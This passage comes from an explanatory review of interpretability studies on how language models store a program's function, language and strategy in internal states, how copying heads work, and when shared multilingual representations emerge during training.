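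The formula doesn't have to be exact. Each combination of function and language might also have a part of its own, *e*(function, language). The edited state would then differ from the ideal one by:

```text
error = average over the other languages of [ e(product, language) − e(sum, language) ]
        − [ e(product, Python) − e(sum, Python) ]
```

If the model still writes a correct program, this error was small enough for later computation to tolerate.

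The researchers used such edits in three tests. In the example, the goal is always a Python program that multiplies digits:

| Test | What the prompt specifies | What the researchers add |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Sum, Python | The change from sum to product |
| Installation | Python, but no function | The change from no function to product |
| Composition | Neither | The change from no function to product, and the change from no language to Python |

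For transport, the researchers also hid the words that named the original function, since these would have contradicted the edit. The edits mostly worked in the two Gemma models and Qwen3.6-27B. Edits for function and language also worked together, although the researchers had calculated them separately and the prompt specified neither. Adding a third edit, for strategy, was less reliable. Edits worked across a range of strengths, but less well when they were very weak or very strong.

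Christensen and colleagues had the models write 20 programs in every language and measured how much of the variation between internal states came from the program's function and how much from the language. As a control, they included a version of Pythia-6.9b, an older model with far less training. In the main models, function accounted for more of the variation in the middle layers, while language accounted for more in the earlier and later layers. Pythia showed signs of the same shift, but language accounted for more at every depth.

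The researchers chose models and tasks that had done well in the masking test, so we can't infer from their success rates how often language models in general store programs this way. The same edits largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2. The model followed the description instead of the edit when the description was visible, and it could hardly write working code when the description was hidden.

The programs also computed only four functions: the sum of a number's digits, their product, the sum of their squares and the count of even digits. Programs for all four can go through the number digit by digit and keep a running result, so an edit might need to change only one step. Turning a digit-sum program into a sorting program would be a harder test of whether an edit can transfer a whole function.

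The wording of the prompts might also explain the result. The researchers described each function in the same English words for every programming language, so averaging over the languages preserved any trace of this wording along with the function. The edit might therefore have worked partly by swapping one phrase for another.

Christensen and colleagues tested this with paraphrases, for instance by calculating an edit from three phrasings and adding it to a prompt that used a fourth. The edits still mostly worked, but less often, and the drop was largest when the edit was calculated in the same programming language as the prompt it was added to. It is therefore unlikely that the edits simply swap one phrase for another, though the state seems to retain some of the wording.

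### Moving one step of a computation

Another experiment tested whether part of a function can be reused. The researchers started with five ways of combining a number's digits: their sum, product, maximum, minimum and alternating sum, which adds and subtracts digits in turn. They then defined four changes, such as doubling the result or squaring each digit first.

To make a model write a Ruby program that doubles the maximum, for example, the researchers calculated the edit for doubling without using the maximum, Ruby or the phrasing of the prompt. The model could succeed only if doubling had a similar effect on its state for different functions. RWKV-7 wrote the correct program in 111 of 160 cases, Qwen3.6-27B in 88, Gemma-4-26B-A4B in 71 and Gemma-4-31B in 48. Random edits and edits for the wrong change never produced the intended program.

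These rates are modest, but the controls make the result convincing. Many of the failures were partial successes, including 48 of RWKV-7's 49 wrong programs, which visibly contained the intended change in an incorrect form. Gemma-4-31B did worst here, although it had written the most correct programs of the three transformers when the example was hidden. Storing a whole function and combining it with a new step may therefore be different abilities.

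The experiment also shows that the sum formula is only an approximation. In Gemma-4-31B, an edit for squaring derived from the digit sum also worked for the product and the maximum, but only at intermediate strengths. When the researchers gradually moved the state from one function to another, the output changed abruptly, and the model wrote fewer valid programs near that change.

### From one example to other languages

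Averages over many prompts can show what several languages share, but a model usually copies meaning from a single text. Christensen and colleagues therefore tested whether the models could rewrite a single program in another language.

In one experiment, researchers let a model read an example and a suffix, then moved the model's internal state at the suffix into a prompt without an example. They named the language for the answer only after this, so the model couldn't have prepared a translation into that language while reading the example. Without the transferred state, the prompt never led to the right program, whether or not random noise was added.

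The four algorithms had invented names. The table shows what each returns for the number 2024:

| Algorithm | What it calculates | Result for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| vantril | How many different digits there are | 3 |
| thulep | The largest digit minus the smallest | 4 |
| kanex | The sum of the digits, with 1 added to each | 12 |
| faromin | The same, but counting each different digit once | 9 |

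The last two are too arbitrary to have a common name. With "digit sum", a model might store only the familiar name and then write the function from memory. It can't do this with "kanex" or "faromin", which it has to work out from the example.

Ten languages give 90 ordered pairs of different languages, or 360 pairs for the four algorithms. The researchers moved the state only for pairs in which the model had already written a correct program with the example hidden. For RWKV-7, from which they couldn't hide the example, they required a correct program in an ordinary run. Adding up their results for the four algorithms gives these totals:

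| Model | Pairs tested | Correct after moving the state | Correct as a share of tested pairs | Correct as a share of all 360 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 | 263 | 93% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 | 248 | 95% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 | 173 | 98% | 48% |
| RWKV-7 13B | 307 | 307 | 100% | 85% |

Christensen and colleagues emphasise the rates for the tested pairs, which range from 93% to 100%. These show that once a suffix state contains a usable version of the program, moving it to another prompt does little harm. The shares of all 360 pairs better indicate how often one example was enough, although some of the untested pairs might have worked. Qwen had particular trouble with the more arbitrary algorithms. With the example hidden, it wrote faromin correctly for only 13 of 90 pairs, compared with 87 for thulep. The researchers had also picked algorithms that did well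 under masking, so even these figures are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen programs.

Still, this is the most direct evidence that a model can copy what a program does. After reading a Haskell program, for example, the model can write a working Java or Ruby version from a single state, without the Haskell text available to copy. RWKV-7's success is less informative because its state also preserves the text, which the model could be translating.

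Averaging the states from several languages produced correct programs for vantril and thulep in 76 of 80 cases. But with the average state for kanex, Gemma-4-31B wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages, leaving out the extra 1 for each digit. States from single examples had worked in 42 of 50 cases, so they must have contained the extra step.

Averaging over languages had made the concept clearer for words, but here it kept the familiar part of the computation and lost the unusual part, possibly because Gemma represents the extra step differently across programming languages, so averaging weakens it. Not every model showed this loss. The averaged state for kanex worked in nine of ten languages for Gemma-4-26B-A4B and in all ten for Qwen.

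The researchers also fine-tuned models on one algorithm at a time, using nine examples that were all in Python, and then asked for the algorithm in the nine other languages. The more capable models could write each algorithm in more than one language. Pythia learnt the algorithms in Python but couldn't write them in other languages, even ones it knew. In this test, the models were recalling the algorithm from training instead of copying it from the prompt, but the result still fits the idea that capable models connect a new algorithm to representations that several programming languages share.

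### Java with a Haskell structure

Strategy is harder to separate from language than function is, because the same strategy can take different forms in different languages. To repeat a calculation, a Java programmer will usually write a loop that updates a variable. Haskell has no such loops, so its programmers use functions that carry a running result from one item to the next.

In one test, Gemma-4-31B had to write a Java function that adds up the squares of a number's digits. The researchers added a strategy edit for iteration, which they had calculated from a Haskell program for an ordinary digit sum. With shorter names, the result looked like this:

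```java
int solve(int n) { return helper(n, 0); }

int helper(int n, int total) {
    if (n == 0) return total;
    int d = n % 10;
    return helper(n / 10, total + d * d);
}
```

When they asked for iteration in words instead, the model wrote a standard Java loop:

```java
int solve(int n) {
    int total = 0;
    while (n > 0) {
        int d = n % 10;
        total += d * d;
        n /= 10;
    }
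    return total;
}
```

Both programs return 13 for 23. The version with the edit is valid Java and squares the digits, so the model kept the language and function of its own prompt. But `helper` calls itself and passes along a running total, as a Haskell programmer might. If the edit had contained only the general idea of iteration, the model would probably have written the `while` loop.

When a strategy edit changed a program, the model often wrote exactly what it would have written if the researchers had asked for that strategy directly. Unusual structures were uncommon, but they appeared more often when the two languages were very different. For some pairs of languages, strategy edits from a single example didn't work at all.

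Christensen and colleagues therefore add a correction to the strategy term that depends on the language:

```text
strategy part of Z ≈ Z_S(strategy) + δ(strategy, language)
```

This fits with the finding that strategy edits worked better when the researchers calculated them in the language of the answer than when they averaged them over other languages. Averaging would remove most of the correction for any one language. A strategy is therefore only partly independent of the programming language. The researchers tested only loops versus recursion, so it isn't clear whether other choices, such as sorting a list or searching it repeatedly, would separate more cleanly from the language.

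### Which attention heads carry the program?

These experiments replace or change the stored keys and values at the suffix, but they don't identify the attention heads that put the information there. Concept induction heads are natural candidates, since they carry meaning from one position to another. No published study seems to have tested whether they also carry information about what a program does.

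The closest study of heads in code models concerns verbatim copying. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Solution or Skeleton?*, placed an unfinished Python function above the one a model had to write. Programmers can mark a function as unfinished with lines such as `pass`, `...` or `raise NotImplementedError`. These lines run differently, but in this setting they all indicate that the real code is missing. A model that copied only this meaning would sometimes use a different marker from the one in the prompt.

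For every marker, the typical model started its own function with exactly the same line in at least 93% of cases and used a different marker in no more than 0.2%. Likewise, the Gemma models and Qwen copied an example word for word when they could see it. Models seem to copy code literally when they can read it, and to copy just its function when they can't.

Even this literal copying didn't depend mainly on token induction heads. In three code models with one to seven billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues disabled the 16 heads that attended most to the body of the unfinished function. This removed 28% to 58% of the body's effect on whether the model wrote code or left a placeholder, while disabling 16 random heads removed at most 4%. Heads that passed a standard test for induction contributed only 7% to 13% of the total positive effect of individual heads. The rest came from a larger group,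 some of which worked by passing information to a few later heads.

Zhang and colleagues didn't calculate concept copying scores, so some of the heads they found could be concept induction heads. Function vector heads are another possibility for the suffix state, because the function a program computes is also the model's task.

The hidden-example test could help decide between these explanations. Researchers would first need to identify both kinds of head in a model such as Gemma-4-31B, since Feucht and colleagues studied older and smaller models. They could then disable one kind while the model reads the suffix, hide the example, and count how many programs still work. If concept induction heads carry the program's function into the suffix state, disabling them should cause many more failures than disabling the same number of random heads. Disabling them only while the model writes would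 show whether the model also needs them to use the information in the suffix state.

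## When does copying by meaning appear during training?

A language model starts with random weights, which training adjusts step by step to improve its predictions of the next token. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so researchers can repeat an experiment at different stages. There is little evidence about copying by meaning early in training, because most published series of checkpoints start after the model has learnt to copy text token by token.

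### Token induction heads come early

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained many small models from scratch to find out when token induction heads form. They varied the context size, which is the number of tokens in each training sequence, and the batch size, which is the number of sequences a model processes before each update of its weights. With *B* for batch size and *C* for context size, this formula fits their results:

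```text
tokens read before induction heads form ≈ 570,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38
```

Pythia's developers used batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each. For batches of that size, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of Pythia's training. The formula's predictions correlated closely with the observed values (r = 0.986) in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

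Token induction heads also need suitable training text, because they are useful only if pairs of tokens recur. Using artificial text based on English word pairs, Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it when it did. When 10% of tokens were repeats of earlier ones, the heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often tokens reappeared.

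In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a much simpler two-layer model that looks up one item in a list of labelled items. They proved that training can change only 19 independent quantities in this model, and found that three of these are enough to form an induction head. The three always emerge in the same order, and the time they take to emerge grows with the square of the list's length.

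In the experiments on ordinary text, by contrast, longer contexts produced induction heads after fewer updates. The two results are compatible because longer passages of ordinary text contain more repetition to learn from, while a longer list in the simple task mainly adds wrong options.

There seems to be no comparable study of concept induction heads. The natural counterpart would vary how often a text repeats a concept in different words and how reliably the earlier mention predicts the later one.

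### Do concept heads grow out of token heads?

Feucht and colleagues calculated their two copying scores at successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. In OLMo-2, some of the heads that end up with the highest concept copying scores had high token copying scores earlier in training. The researchers suggest that concept heads may develop from token heads. Pythia shows no such clear pattern.

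The suggestion is plausible because a token induction head can already find the earlier occurrence of a text. To copy a whole word, it would have to attend to the word's last token instead of its first and pass on the information the model has stored there.

But the scores could change this way even if the head itself hardly changed. A head can score highly on concept copying only once earlier layers combine a word's tokens at its last position and later layers can turn the result back into tokens. If those layers develop late, a head that has long attended to the ends of words will look like a new concept head. The researchers also plot the scores of only four heads of each kind per model, chosen by their final ranking, so it isn't clear how common the pattern is. A direct test would be to disable the early token heads for the rest of training and see whether concept heads still form elsewhere.

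More training doesn't reliably separate the two groups of copying heads. Among the models Feucht and colleagues studied, the groups overlap more in OLMo-2-7b, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens, than in Llama-2-7b, which was trained on 2 trillion. Feucht and colleagues propose that Pythia's two kinds of copying are hard to tell apart because its training was short, and that might still be the reason in Pythia's case.

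### A shared space for words

The best evidence about when shared meanings appear comes from Körner and colleagues, who repeated their averaging test at 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B.

The first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, or just over 1% of the model's training. Many of the outputs from the first two checkpoints were gibberish or clearly unrelated to the right answer, but by the second, the model could copy English words consistently. For a while it tended to copy words instead of translating them. For example, it translated the French "coin" into English as "coin", when the right answer was "corner".

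Soon afterwards, patching in the averaged states worked about as well as, or better than, ordinary translation for most pairs of languages, and this held for the rest of training. Körner and colleagues conclude that a shared concept space forms early and then improves gradually.

The comparison with ordinary translation overstates the patch's benefit, because some of the gains come from the model copying less or choosing a different word sense, and the model copied especially often early in training. The patched model's ability to write the right word at all does support an early shared space, because the averages came from languages that weren't in the prompt.

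Languages reached this space to different degrees, depending partly on how much text in each language the model was trained on. Word frequency also mattered within a language. The model produced the most common English words correctly from early on, but almost never got some rare ones right.

Languages with less training data improved in the last tenth of training, when the developers introduced texts translated into several languages at once. Before that, most of the translated text had been paired with English. Körner and colleagues think the new texts drew the languages closer together. But the developers also more than tripled the share of high-quality text then, so the two effects are hard to separate. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) gives another reason to doubt this explanation. In its models, representations began to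 align early whether or not there was much translated text. The translated text seemed to help mainly in the first 20,000 steps.

Results from two other models suggest that the timing depends on the data. Apertus 8B, which was trained on more than 1,800 languages, already passed the patching test at its first public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, and hardly improved later. OLMo-2-7b was trained almost entirely on English, and its data included other languages largely by accident. Its results improved more gradually over training. In OLMo-2, the states from English prompts worked better than the averages, especially early in training.

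### Was there a separate stage for each language?

If a model first learnt each language separately and merged them later, states from English should start to work earlier in training than averages over other languages. Körner and colleagues found little sign of this in EuroLLM, where the two mostly improved together.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that many language-specific features in BLOOM, an open multilingual model, merged as training progressed. At an early checkpoint, after 6 billion tokens, the model often had a separate feature for each language, such as one that detected main verbs only in English. The features that worked across languages mostly detected punctuation. By 55 billion tokens, the model also had a shared feature for the concept of a boss.

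EuroLLM's first checkpoint comes at 48 billion tokens, close to the second of these two points, so the EuroLLM results don't rule out that the model went through the same separate stage earlier. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and most of the BLOOM features concern grammar rather than nouns.

Even when a model's representations align across languages, it may not use them equally well in each one. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) measured how consistently models ranked answers to factual questions across languages. For pairs of languages with the same script, this consistency reached about 0.75 to 0.80 after 2 billion tokens and then barely changed, while the models' representations kept aligning throughout training. The early consistency may partly reflect shared spellings, since names often look the same in languages with the same script.

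### Copying an example or combining its parts

A model can also fail to go beyond copying within a single language. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested this with made-up words whose endings have meanings. A prompt in their style looks like this:

```text
small lom = lom-ka
big tav = tav-ru
one bif = bif-es
many dop = dop-in
small one gal = gal-ka-es
small many ner = ner-ka-in
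big one sut = sut-ru-es
big many pim =
```

The right answer is "pim-ru-in", which combines the endings for "big" and "many". The prompt never shows these two endings together. A model that imitates the nearest example, "sut-ru-es", will write "pim-ru-es". Every prompt has new words and endings, so a model can't answer from memory.

This is simpler than translation, because both endings are in the prompt and the model could copy each one literally. But the model still has to choose them by meaning and produce a form that isn't in the text.

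Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 models. Six gave the copied answer a much higher probability: all five Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the smallest Qwen2.5. Eight gave the right answer a much higher probability, including Gemma-3-4B, the two larger OLMo-2 models and the Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. The other three were in between. Size alone doesn't determine the result, since Qwen3-1.7B combined the endings and Pythia-12B didn't.

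The copying models might simply have missed the word "many" in the question. To check, the researchers started with questions about a combination that the prompt had shown, such as "big one". They took the state at "many" from a second prompt and put it in place of the state at "one". If the new combination was also in the prompt, the Pythia models wrote the full form it called for 59% to 69% of the time. If it was the missing one, they almost never did:

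| Model | Copied answer's share of the two answers' probability | Wrote the unseen form | Wrote the unseen form after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia models | 73–91% | 1–5% | At most 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 21% | 30% | 26% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9% | 43% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 72% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 93% | 91% |

So the Pythia models can use the requested word to choose between forms they have seen, but they rarely use it to build a new one. The last two columns are close in every row, which also suggests that the patch did little damage. However, the researchers patched every model after the same early layer, and the best layer varied between models, so these figures may understate what some models can do.

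### The order in which OLMo-2 learnt the task

Checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B show how long it took to get from the parts of this task to the whole. The token counts in the table come from curves fitted to the checkpoint results, except for the change of control, which is a range between two checkpoints:

| Tokens read | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| 11 billion | Start the answer with the new word in 85% of cases |
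| 76 billion | Give the right ending for "small" or "big" in 70% of cases |
| 224 billion | Write combinations shown in the prompt in half of cases |
| 338 billion | Give the right ending for "one" or "many" in 70% of cases |
| 336–630 billion | Rely more on the requested word than on the nearest example |
| 1.5 trillion | Rank the unseen form first among four options more often than chance |
| 3.6 trillion | Write the unseen form in 15% of cases |

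Yang and colleagues measured what the model relied on by blocking the answer's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. Early in training, blocking the conflicting ending in the nearest example changed the balance between the two answers most, but later, blocking the requested word had the largest effect. This shift happened about a trillion tokens before the model did better than chance, so it would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

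OLMo-3-7B and Comma, a model from another group, followed the same broad order. An older OLMo model didn't, since its reliance on the two parts of the prompt shifted back and forth as its accuracy rose. The order also depends on the format. When the researchers replaced the endings with short codes, OLMo-2-7B learnt to write unseen combinations at about 131 billion tokens, long before it could reliably write the ones it had been shown.

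Pythia's training stopped at 300 billion tokens, just before the change began in OLMo-2. More text might not have been enough for Pythia, since OLMoE, a model related to OLMo-2, was trained on 5 trillion tokens without learning the task. Comma, however, made the change by 545 billion tokens.

The kind of text seems to matter more. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model that preferred the copied answer, and replaced 3% of its text with artificial documents that define endings and then ask for them. After only 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share had fallen from 82% to almost zero, and the model wrote the unseen form in 56% of cases. Ordinary passages that define a term and use it later had no such effect, even after a billion tokens. Pythia-1.4B also learnt the task within 50 steps of direct training, so its network was evidently capable of it.

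Suppressing token copying didn't enable the models to write the right form on their own. In the smaller SmolLM2-360M, the researchers penalised ten heads for attending to the conflicting ending until they almost stopped, but the model still never wrote the right form. In a Pythia model, replacing the outputs of the 16 strongest token induction heads raised the rate of correct endings from 2% to 36%, but only when the researchers supplied the tokens before the ending. Token copying can therefore block a better answer, but a model needs training before it can produce one.

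### Three functions in eight artificial languages

None of these studies controls everything a model reads, but Christensen and colleagues did so in a toy experiment. They trained small transformers on artificial "programs", which are strings of the symbols 0, 1 and 2 generated by one of three functions. The first function usually makes every third symbol the sum of the previous two, with 3 counted as 0 and 4 as 1. The second rarely repeats a symbol. The third drifts slowly between favouring 0, 1 and 2.

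Each string is also in one of eight languages. A language writes most symbols with tokens that all eight share, but about a fifth of them with tokens of its own. In this simplified example, language A has its own tokens a, b and c, and language B has α, β and γ:

```text
symbols:      1 2 0   2 2 1
language A:   1 c 0   2 2 b
language B:   1 2 α   γ 2 1
```

The transformer receives only the tokens, with no explicit information that functions and languages exist. The strings also contain runs of blanks, which carry no information about the function or the language. In their tests, the researchers used four blanks after a prompt as the suffix.

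They trained two kinds of transformer. In one, each layer could attend only to the current token and the seven before it, while in the other, each layer could attend to everything before it. Both reached a next-token prediction loss less than 0.001 nats above the lowest possible value (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit).

The researchers then repeated the composition test they had run on large models. They added function and language edits at the blanks after a prompt that specified neither a function nor a language. The model with the short window predicted the right kind of tokens in 99% of trials, compared with 9% for the model with full attention.

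The full-attention model also failed a simpler test. When the researchers gave it a prompt that did specify the function and language, and then hid that prompt, it passed only 8% of trials. Its state at the blanks contained almost no information about the function, so an edit there had almost nothing to change.

The difference makes sense because a model with full attention can look back at the original tokens whenever it needs them, while a model with a short window has to pass the information forward before the tokens go out of reach. Each layer can carry it up to seven positions, so several layers can carry it across a long gap. With 16 blanks instead of four, no blank within reach of the next token could attend to the prompt directly, but the edits still worked.

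The experiment shows that two models can predict equally well while only one has a reusable state at a given position. But a model that fails the test at that position may still have a reusable state elsewhere. The model with full attention, for example, may represent functions in a reusable way at the original tokens, which the experiment didn't test. The same could be true of large models that fail such tests, such as Mistral-Small-3.2.

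### Why would a model learn shared meanings?

Christensen and colleagues argue that sharing saves space. Suppose a function takes up 10 dimensions of a model's state and each of 20 languages needs 5 of its own:

```text
a copy of the function for each language:  20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions
one copy for all languages:                10 + 20 × 5   = 110 dimensions
```

Sharing one representation saves more dimensions as the number of languages grows. In the toy experiment, separate copies are estimated to take about 200 dimensions and a shared one about 20. Both transformers had only 64 dimensions at each position, so sharing would have helped both. Saving dimensions might therefore explain why a model shares a representation, but it can't explain why only one of the two had a shared representation at the blanks.

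The need to pass information forward explains that better. It might also help explain why some large models do so well with a hidden prompt. The best models in that test either mix full attention with short-window or recurrent layers, or are recurrent throughout. But they are also newer and better at coding, so their design may not be the cause. Even the toy comparison is confounded, because the short-window model had eight layers and the other had four.

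The amount of training data matters up to a point, since every ability in these studies took time to appear. But OLMoE and SmolLM2 show that the amount can matter less than whether the text gives a model practice at the task.

Languages may also lead to similar representations because people use them to describe the same world. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tests this with models that each learnt a single language from separate text. These models cannot save space by sharing representations between languages, but a rotation calculated from translated sentences could still line up their representations. The same rotation could also carry over content that a model was able to use. Saving space might then explain only why a multilingual model keeps one copy of this structure instead of several rotated ones.

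The toy experiment would be a good way to distinguish these explanations because researchers can change one thing at a time. If models share to save space, wider models should share less because they have room for separate copies. If the shared state is at the blanks because the model needs to pass information forward, it should fade there as the window grows, even with the number of layers fixed, but should still be detectable at the original tokens. If sharing depends on the amount of data, it should keep increasing with training at every width and window size.

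The equivalent experiment for large models would be to train two models that differ only in their attention windows, using the same multilingual text and code for both. Researchers would need checkpoints from before the first billion tokens, when token induction heads form, and could compute the copying scores and run the averaging and hidden-example tests on each. This would also show whether copying by meaning appears at the same time for words and programs. No study has yet compared the two in a single model.
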